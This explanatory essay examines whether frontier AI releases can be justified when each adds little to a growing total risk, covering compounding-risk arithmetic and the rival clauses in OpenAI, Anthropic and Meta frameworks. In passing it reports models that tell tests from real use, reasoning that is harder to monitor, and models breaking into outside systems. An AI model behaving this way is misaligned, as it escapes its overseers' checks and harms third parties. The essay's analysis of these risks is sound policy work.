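# Justifying the deployment of frontier AI when each deployment adds little to a growing total risk

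## How small risks add up across developers and releases

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They release new models in quick succession. Each release may add only slightly to the danger that AI already poses, for instance by making a cyberattack somewhat easier to carry out, but together the releases may add a great deal. Whether a developer may still release its next model is partly a factual question and partly an ethical one.

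In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (August 2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a passenger riding in a taxi with two close relatives. As they near a canal, the bridge begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström compares this to the decision Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, faced over whether to release GPT-5. The hoped-for benefit was a useful product for many millions of customers, but the risk was far worse than a car crash, because the AI system might be able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and possibly to kill them all.

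Häggström grants that the two cases differ in three ways. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe. The stakes are larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and a rogue AI might kill eight billion people instead of four. And the driver asks permission, while AI developers do not. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen the case for restraint. The missing permission plainly does. It is less clear that the unknown probability does, because it may be far below 1% as well as above it. His argument on that point depends on his further claim that developers must show the risk is small before they deploy.

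The taxi case is also limited to one taxi and one jump, whereas OpenAI's rivals are exposing the same people to risks of their own, and each company expects to take another risk before long. A passenger might reasonably accept a single jump at a much lower risk and still object to a driver who jumps at every bridge.

### Deployment, and several meanings of risk

Deploying a model means putting it to use, whether through public release, access for a few selected customers, or use inside the company that built it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the most advanced systems are often used internally first. Outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use.

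The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A system's absolute risk is all of its risk, without comparison to anything else. Its marginal risk is the difference it makes relative to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes several possible baselines: human performance on the same task, the models available in an earlier year such as 2023, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

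The risk a new model adds can depend heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison. To use invented figures, suppose that a certain kind of attack succeeds once in 100 attempts with the tools of 2023, five times with the best model that rivals now offer, and six times with a new model. The new model adds five percentage points compared with the 2023 tools and one compared with the rival model. Both figures are correct, but the public can learn very little from either unless the developer names the baseline.

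Developers favor marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, for a good reason. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, so, as Williams and colleagues note, people can often compare two systems even when they cannot quantify the absolute risk of either. But when the baseline is rivals' current models, each release raises it and the next developer measures from the higher level. The cumulative risk, which is the total of these small increases across many developers and releases, may therefore never appear in anyone's assessment.

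Safety regulators also distinguish the risk to one person from the risk to a society. Under *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers societal risk as well as the individual risk to a hypothetical person at greatest risk, who may live outside the site. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". For hazards that could cause a major accident, societal concerns often weigh far more heavily than individual risk in deciding what is unacceptable, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

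If an AI deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the risk to each person is slight, but the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. Häggström calls that a great many corpses for a single technical product. He does not base his case on this calculation, since decision theorists dispute how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Still, it shows why a developer cannot justify a deployment just by pointing out how small the risk is to each user.

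### Across developers and across releases

Risk accumulates across developers when several companies each deploy a slightly dangerous model. Williams and colleagues observe that if one such model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two could double that chance. Each company may reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, but the industry can still reach a level of danger that no company chose and no regulator was monitoring. They compare this to a frog that fails to notice the water heating.

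Risk also accumulates across releases, even with only one developer. Häggström makes this point using the "Faust parameter", which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working with OpenAI. Aaronson defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would tolerate in exchange for what AI development may bring. He does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the present level of risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

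Aaronson's 2% is the extinction risk he would accept for the whole venture of developing AI. Häggström warns against accepting that risk again for every model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After "a few dozen releases", humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

The arithmetic behind the warning is short. Let p be the probability that a release causes the catastrophe, so that it passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the releases are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, then n of them all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore

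1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 2%, the total is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after the 35th. Smaller risks take longer to reach the same place:

| Risk accepted for each release | Total after 10 releases | Total after 35 | Total after 100 | Total passes 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 50.7% | 86.7% | the 35th release |
| 1% | 9.6% | 29.7% | 63.4% | the 69th |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% | the 693rd |

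Thirty-five releases could happen within a year. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, meaning a policy on which dangers the developer tests for and which safeguards it will apply. If each released three models a year, the total would pass 35 within twelve months. If 2% were meant as the ceiling for all 35 releases together, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Dividing up a total in this way is the simplest form of risk budget.

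Häggström adopts the 2% for the sake of argument, and no one has measured such a figure for any model. The risk could also vary between releases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, cites Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how a single release's new capabilities can reshape the risks insurers face.

The formula also assumes that the risks of different releases are independent. The same study describes linked losses, for example through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) that works on every company's models. The total risk for 35 releases could stay close to 2% if one hidden flaw determines the outcome of every release, but it could exceed the formula's figure if systems make one another more dangerous. The multiplication is exact even without independence if 2% is the risk that remains at each release after accounting for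 everything learned from the earlier, harmless ones. A developer who reassesses the risk at each release and accepts a true risk of 2% every time therefore faces the growing total risk that Häggström describes.

Applying the formula carelessly to survey results can give a misleading total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, the panel saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continued. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, a much lower bar than extinction. The risk categories overlap, so they can't be combined as if they were independent. An AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, belongs under both "dangerous capabilities"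 and "weapons and cyberattacks". The formula gives a total of 85% for eighteen independent risks of 10%, but here that figure would count some disasters twice. The inputs are also averaged opinions rather than observed frequencies.

Developers also lack a settled way to add up risks properly. Ziosi and colleagues find that, under safety frameworks, developers mostly decide whether to accept each of a model's risks separately, and that the frameworks often omit the criteria for combining risks or leave them implicit. The difficulty therefore arises even within a single release, before anyone adds the risks from other models or companies.

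### What could go wrong

Four kinds of harm are at issue. First, people may misuse a model to build weapons or attack computer systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Second, a system may cause an accident by failing at an ordinary task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 case in which an AI coding tool wiped a software company's database. Third, humans may lose control of AI systems with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio and colleagues note that this is harder to guard against because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities. Fourth, AI may gradually damage people's judgement, relationships and institutions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of companion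 apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

Accidents and misuse add up differently. Accidents tend to increase with the number of people using unsafe systems, so a second company's unsafe chatbot adds victims even if the first company's is just as bad. The harm a model adds through misuse depends largely on whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. If so, the harm may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one model would have been enough to bring it about.

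The formula describes repeated chances of one decisive event, so it does not fit gradual damage. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts such events with an accumulative path to catastrophe, in which many smaller harms build up until they cross a critical threshold. On that path, the harm itself accumulates as well as its probability. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that a count of small failures misses part of the process, because an earlier use of AI can change a later decision. For example, an institution that relies repeatedly on similar AI recommendations may entrench the same bias in case after case. A developer may find no single release that caused such damage, but that is weak evidence that the releases were harmless.

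### Making a difference, and whether it matters

A common defence of deploying a frontier model is that if one company does not do it, another will. Häggström lists this thought among the likely motives of the leading AI companies, but insists that explaining conduct does not excuse it. The defence combines a factual claim, that this deployment makes little difference to the total risk, with a moral claim, that the difference a deployment makes determines whether it is permissible.

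A variant of the taxi case separates them. Suppose a second driver is waiting behind the first and will certainly jump the bridge with the same family if the first refuses. The first driver's jump now adds nothing to the family's danger. Some people will think this justifies the jump. Others will say that a driver has no right to risk the lives of passengers who have said no, and that the second driver is responsible for his own actions.

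Critics dispute both the AI companies' factual claim that a deployment adds little risk and their moral claim that this makes it acceptable. On the factual claim, Williams and colleagues examine companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards once a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. They argue that this could raise the total risk by more than the companies suppose, for instance because attackers can combine two models to do what neither allows alone. On the moral claim, Häggström proposes in slides for an ethics webinar that anyone about to build something that might kill all humans should back off, whether or not a neighbour may be building the same thing. The dispute is largely about evidence unless that principle is sound, in which case the developer would be in the wrong even if a perfect measurement showed no added risk.

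Deployment is a form of risk imposition, which means it exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. It therefore raises a moral question that someone risking only their own life could perhaps ignore. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to the risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing them to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

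There are five main views on when a developer may deploy under these conditions. The first is that a developer may deploy if its model adds little to the existing risk. The second is that a careful developer may deploy because its presence at the frontier leads to a better outcome than leaving the field to less careful rivals. The third starts from the claims of the people exposed, and holds that imposing a grave risk on them without their permission wrongs them, whatever other companies do. The fourth is contractualism, which asks what rules people could reasonably agree to live under, and would allow deployment only on terms that everyone exposed could accept. The fifth treats responsibility as collective, so each developer answers for the danger that all of them create together, however small its own share.

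## The view that a small added risk can be acceptable

The case for deploying a model that adds little risk starts from the general claim that a decision should be judged by what it changes. Any danger that exists whether or not a developer releases its model gives the developer no reason to prefer either choice. If rivals have already given attackers a certain capability, for example, the developer cannot remove that capability by withholding its own model.

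Companies mostly apply this reasoning to safeguards, which use computing power and can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presented Astra, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI warned that its safety checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

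OpenAI's checks are worth the burden they place on defenders if they keep a dangerous tool from attackers. But if a rival released an equally capable model with no checks, attackers would use that one. OpenAI's checks would then hinder defenders without stopping attackers, and keeping them would leave the world slightly worse off.

A little algebra shows how the argument works. Let r be the probability of a catastrophe given everything that rivals have already released. A new model adds a to that probability without a certain safeguard, and a smaller amount b with it. If the catastrophe would kill H people, the expected number of deaths that the safeguard prevents is

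H × [(r + a) − (r + b)] = H × (a − b).

With invented figures of a million deaths for H, 0.1% for a and 0.02% for b, the safeguard prevents 800 expected deaths, which would justify a heavy burden. If a rival's release cuts a to 0.001% and b to 0.0002%, the safeguard prevents eight expected deaths.

Eight deaths is still more than none. The argument is conclusive only when a and b are equal, meaning the safeguard achieves nothing. Otherwise the developer has to weigh a small benefit against a cost and say how small a benefit is too small to justify that cost. Whether rivals' releases shrink the added risk that far is a separate, factual question.

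The calculation no longer includes the background risk r. Defenders of the view think this is right, since the developer cannot change r. But it means the answer is the same whether r is one in a million or one in two.

### Comparison as ordinary good practice

Doctors also judge risks by comparison. They test a new drug against a placebo or an existing treatment, because a patient who recovers after taking the drug might have recovered without it.

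Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues brought this way of thinking into the debate about AI misuse with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Other researchers had warned that open models, which anyone can download and modify, could help people plan cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much the models helped beyond what a criminal could get from existing technology, such as a search engine. Their method has six steps: identify the threat, estimate the risk without open models, consider the existing defences, look for evidence of what open models add, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties.

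They found the existing research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, and thought that researchers disagreed partly because each study had covered different steps. They called for better evidence, and their findings do not justify assuming that the added risk was small.

In 2024, AI models were mostly compared with tools that existed before modern AI. That comparison is no longer reassuring for the strongest models. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack, which no search engine can do. Once a model far exceeds the older tools, its added risk can look small only in comparison with other AI models, which is the comparison made in the companies' clauses on rivals.

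Rail engineers have a principle with a similar logic, known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, for "globally at least as good". The European railway standard EN 50126 describes it as one way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. GAMAB requires a new train, tram or metro system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent system already in service. "Globally" means that engineers compare whole systems, so a new metro may be worse in one respect, such as the risk of passengers falling on the platform, if it makes up for this elsewhere. The principle is attractive because it uses the existing system as the standard, so nobody has to agree on a tolerable number of deaths.

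OpenAI uses a related idea from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI considers it unnecessary to update a model's risk report if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code.

GAMAB supports the companies' clauses less than it appears to. A passenger who takes the new metro is not also riding the old one, so a safer new system tends to reduce the total risk. But a new AI model usually joins its rivals on the market, so it can raise the total risk even if it is the safest of them. The principle also raises standards over time, since each improved system can serve as the reference for the next. A developer that weakens its safeguards after a rival's release is lowering the standard, and its reference is a system that perhaps nobody should have accepted.

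The word "globally" also sets a standard that is hard to meet. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is much better at attacking software, so an attacker who gets through gains more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The refusal rates alone therefore can't establish whether Astra is safer or more dangerous overall.

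### The clauses at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Meta put the comparison into its definition of danger. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack if the company could not mitigate the risk. It put models that would give significant help without enabling the whole attack in a lower category, and said it would not release them until it had reduced the risk. On a strict reading of "uniquely", if two companies each had a model that would enable the same attack, both models could escape the top category because neither would be the only one to enable it.

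OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) credits Meta's document as an influence but uses a different comparison. One of its criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using tools available in, for example, 2021. A harm can therefore still count as net new even if a rival's 2026 model already makes it possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a similar approach to novel chemical and biological weapons, giving a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. Both companies use a fixed baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous but let the baseline change when they decide what to do about the danger.

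The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* took a broader position. The company wrote that certain safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. For example, strong security at one company does little to keep a capability from a thief who can steal an equally capable model from a rival. The passage reads as a general caveat, and Google DeepMind did not include a procedure like the one OpenAI published two months later.

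OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires for the same capability, on four conditions. It must:

- rigorously confirm what the rival has done;
- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
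- acknowledge the change publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show this.

OpenAI summarised these conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The next day, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements.

The condition that a developer stay more protective than its rival does not follow from the argument about consequences. If a safeguard changes nothing, that argument gives no reason to keep any of it. OpenAI gives a different reason, which is to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition would help with that, because two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But it ties the minimum to the least careful developer anywhere. If a third company released a model with almost no protection, both could lower their safeguards to just above that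 level, provided they met the other conditions.

So the decision to deploy depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, and OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully". OpenAI also makes that judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders, recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, and senior management decides.

In its ordinary decisions about any model with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's advisory group must also consider, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. The duty to announce an adjustment is in the separate clause on lowering safeguards, so a comparison with rivals could make a release easier to approve without OpenAI having to say so publicly.

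Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious danger thresholds. OpenAI's statement that day described stricter monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention the clause on rivals, so it was unclear whether OpenAI meant to keep it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, has no such clause, but OpenAI said there that it would also continue to use the Preparedness Framework.

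### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. Three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy treat rivals' conduct in different ways:

| Version | What has to happen first | What Anthropic may then do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments |
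| 2.0, October 2024 | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards, because the increase in risk from Anthropic would be "small" | Acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on its own marginal risk being low | Go ahead with development and deployment | Publish a fuller justification and, if marginal risk plays a major role, obtain approval from the board and an independent trust |

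Over these three versions, the exception became easier to invoke, while the duties attached to it grew. In 2023, Anthropic had in mind a case in which AI would help stop a reckless state. A year later, any developer with weak enough safeguards could trigger the exception. Since February 2026, it has not depended on any particular rival's actions. Anthropic needs only to argue that the risk from its own systems is relatively low, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". By calling those risks unavoidable, Anthropic treats them as fixed.

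Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 of its policy as a comprehensive rewrite. In the policy, Anthropic says the previous version committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, regardless of whether other developers did the same. That overstates the earlier commitment, since the October 2024 clause already took other developers' conduct into account. Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies could end up setting the pace. That is a different argument from the claim that a small added risk can be acceptable.

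Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and its list of changes shows none since February to what Anthropic must do when it relies on marginal risk. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, it has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds fairly little to the total. This partly addresses the weakness in the algebra above, where the background risk dropped out.

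If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, the policy requires it to say what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and how that comparison affected its assessment. Anthropic must also describe any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and report what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation. These requirements apply to every model the report covers, though Anthropic may treat similar models together.

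If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, approve the report and then inform the board and the trust.

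These terms are more demanding than OpenAI's, at least on paper. OpenAI's clause covers only risk, while Anthropic has to defend the benefits of going ahead, and the trustees can refuse.

The policy has some gaps. Anthropic decides for itself how much its case depends on marginal risk. If it concludes that the argument played some role but not a major one, it must give the public the extra explanation but does not need the trust's approval. Risk Reports do not accompany every release, so the public may see the full justification only after a model is in use. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy does not expressly require that analysis to include the comparison with competitors. Anthropic may also redact sensitive material from the public report if it discloses each redaction.

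The larger gap is that the policy sets no level of total risk above which even a small addition would be unacceptable, though it does require Anthropic to admit that the total risk is high.

### Whether companies have used the clauses

It is uncertain whether any company has yet relied on one of these clauses to release a model or lower its safeguards.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. In its announcement, OpenAI relied on its framework's ordinary test, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not appeal to other companies' releases, although it could have argued that rivals were close behind. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding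 back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI did not openly use the clause for Astra, but weaker evidence that rivals' models played no part, because the advisory group routinely considers them.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report that includes the comparison with competitors and the account of its advocacy would be a sign that Anthropic had relied partly on marginal risk to justify its decision. This would not necessarily mean that Anthropic had weakened any safeguard, since the policy now covers decisions about whether to go ahead at all.

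### Why an airline could not say the same

An airline could not justify cutting back on maintenance by telling passengers that a rival's planes were crashing more often. It is fair to ask why an AI developer should be able to justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a rival's more dangerous systems.

One reply is that airlines have a regulator, which certifies aircraft, licenses the companies that fly them, and can ground both. If a rival's planes keep crashing, the regulator grounds them. A careful airline can therefore expect its competitors to meet the same standards, and has no reason to assume their crashes will continue.

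AI developers mostly have nothing comparable. California and the EU have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses its own models, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and writes the justification. Anthropic recommends instead that third parties oversee all the relevant frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough, which would bring AI somewhat closer to aviation.

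The reply explains why a developer cannot count on anyone to remove the danger its rivals create. It does less to justify lowering safeguards, because a regulator would also have checked the developer's claim that the added risk was small. Without a regulator, the developer judges that claim itself, with a great deal of money at stake.

The airline example also differs from AI misuse in that crashes are accidents, and the deaths one airline causes add to those caused by others. Even someone who cares only about marginal risk would therefore condemn cutting back on maintenance. The argument for lowering AI safeguards is strong only where a rival's model makes the safeguard redundant, which happens mainly with misuse.

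Many AI failures are more like plane crashes, in that each one adds its own harm. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had also breached real-world systems during testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's breaches did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all the safeguards the company requires for a dangerous capability, including those meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own. A clause limited to misuse would fit the argument much better.

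## The view that a careful developer makes the outcome better

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the world could become more dangerous if Anthropic held back while others went ahead. This is a stronger claim than saying that its models add little risk, because on this view a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part.

A company that justifies a release by its small added risk has to compare its model with its rivals' models, while one that claims to improve the outcome has to compare how events would unfold overall if it competed at the frontier and if it didn't. Under the second argument, a company could defend releasing a fairly dangerous model, provided the release helped to prevent something worse.

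The arguments also differ over safeguards. A company that looks only at its added risk has a reason to drop a safeguard that a rival's model makes redundant, but a company that claims to improve the outcome has a reason to stay well ahead of its rivals on safety, because the benefit it claims comes from its care. If it lowered its safeguards almost to their level, it would lose much of its justification for taking part.

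### The steps of the argument

The argument has five premises: others will build the systems anyway; it matters who leads; safety research needs the strongest models; a leading company can influence its rivals and the law; and these gains outweigh the harm of speeding up the race.

This view depends on the replacement premise, that someone else will build frontier AI if a careful developer does not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a version of it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), which explains why he left a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He thinks advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify building superintelligence at such a risk. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility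 that others will build it anyway.

The premise that the technology will arrive anyway is less secure about timing, since Anthropic's rivals would presumably build similar systems without it, but perhaps later. Carlsmith points out that imagining the industry without Anthropic also means imagining what its staff would be doing instead. Some might be speeding up a less careful company, and others might be working for a regulator.

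Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a CNN interview in September 2026 that it matters who leads in AI. If the industry goes too slowly, he said, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" (quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*). He had also written that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

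Authoritarian governments pose a different danger from careless companies, because a government might handle AI safely and still use it to oppress people. This danger is a reason to want some company in a democracy to stay ahead, but that company could be OpenAI or Google DeepMind. To justify its own place at the frontier, Anthropic must also argue that it is more careful than they are.

Anthropic argues in its policy that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Some dangers may appear only in very advanced systems, and researchers couldn't learn about those from older ones. But people can study a model without owning the company that built it. Financial Express reported that in September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If those arrangements work, safety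 research becomes a weaker reason to have one's own frontier company. A developer can also study a model without selling it. Research depends on deployment mostly for funding, since a company with no product would struggle to pay for its next model.

Anthropic offers some evidence of its influence. It published its first policy in September 2023, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic admits that other hopes were not met. The US federal government did little, and little agreement about the danger emerged even as models approached dangerous capabilities.

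The timing fits Anthropic's account, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, may also have influenced both Anthropic and its rivals. It was developing and promoting the idea of such policies in 2023. Publishing a framework also demands far less of a rival than delaying a product, so if Anthropic did lead its rivals to publish frameworks, that is limited evidence that it could lead them to delay products.

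The final premise concerns the race between AI developers, since another strong competitor may lead the others to hurry and its research may help them directly. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic's researchers have accelerated AI in the past, for example through Amodei's work on early GPT models. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

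### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Suppose a careful developer's system would cause a catastrophe with probability 15%, and a rival's with probability 30%. Suppose also that only one developer's system will turn out to matter, perhaps because it is the first to reach some decisive level of capability. Without the careful developer, the total risk is 30%. If it enters and has a 30% chance of being the one that matters, the total is

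0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 30% = 25.5%.

The careful developer's entry lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, to 25.5%. But if it also speeds up the race, and this adds s percentage points to every developer's risk, the total becomes (25.5 + s)%, which is higher than without entry whenever s is more than 4.5.

More generally, let q be the chance that the careful developer is the one that matters, c the risk from its system and r the risk from a rival's. Entry lowers the total risk only if

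s < q × (r − c).

Modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Total risk with entry (30% without) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| The race adds 6 points to everyone's risk | 31.5% |
| The careful developer's own risk is 25% | 28.5% |
| Its own risk is 25% and the race adds 2 points to everyone's | 30.5% |
| Its example lowers its rivals' risk to 27% | 23.4% |

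In the fourth row, the company overestimates its own care and overlooks a small effect on the race. It believes it has cut the risk by 4.5 points but has actually raised it by half a point.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only one developer matters. Suppose instead that any developer's system could cause the catastrophe, that the rivals together pose a 30% risk whether or not the careful developer enters, and that its own 15% risk is independent of theirs. Its entry then raises the total risk from 30% to 1 − (0.7 × 0.85), or 40.5%. Entry would lower the risk if the careful developer took a rival's place instead of joining the others. That is plausible in a race to build the first system that could seize control, but much less plausible for ordinary accidents, which add up across companies.

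The argument for entering the race also does not by itself justify any particular release. A company enters once but releases models every few months, and each release might make rivals hurry again while barely improving the company's chance of being the developer whose care affects the outcome. A developer that relies on this view therefore needs to explain what the next release would achieve that withholding or delaying it would not.

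Even where a careful developer's entry helps, the remaining risk may be appalling. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. Amodei replied that he mostly agreed, and that Coxon had also called Anthropic the most responsible player. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the careful developer in the example is half as dangerous as its rivals but still gambles with everyone's lives at odds of about one in seven.

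Carlsmith believes that Anthropic's presence probably helps, but also that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains. This was a promise of unilateral restraint, in which a developer holds back without assurance that its rivals will do so too. The policy had exceptions, but many people understood it as a firm promise.

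If a careful developer's presence makes the world safer, its promise to stop training could do harm. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

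Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, gave a much fuller defence in a personal essay published the day the policy came out. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of their main aims.

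Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. It led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical and biological weapons. That work took cooperation from many busy departments, and he doubts it would have happened without a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

To meet its targets for more capable models, Anthropic would have had to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from government-backed thieves. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

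He also doubts that a pause would have made anyone safer, because he believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. If a rival wants to race even when others would stop, no agreement to stop is possible. Carlsmith makes a similar point about developers who intend to proceed regardless. How rivals would actually respond is a separate, empirical question.

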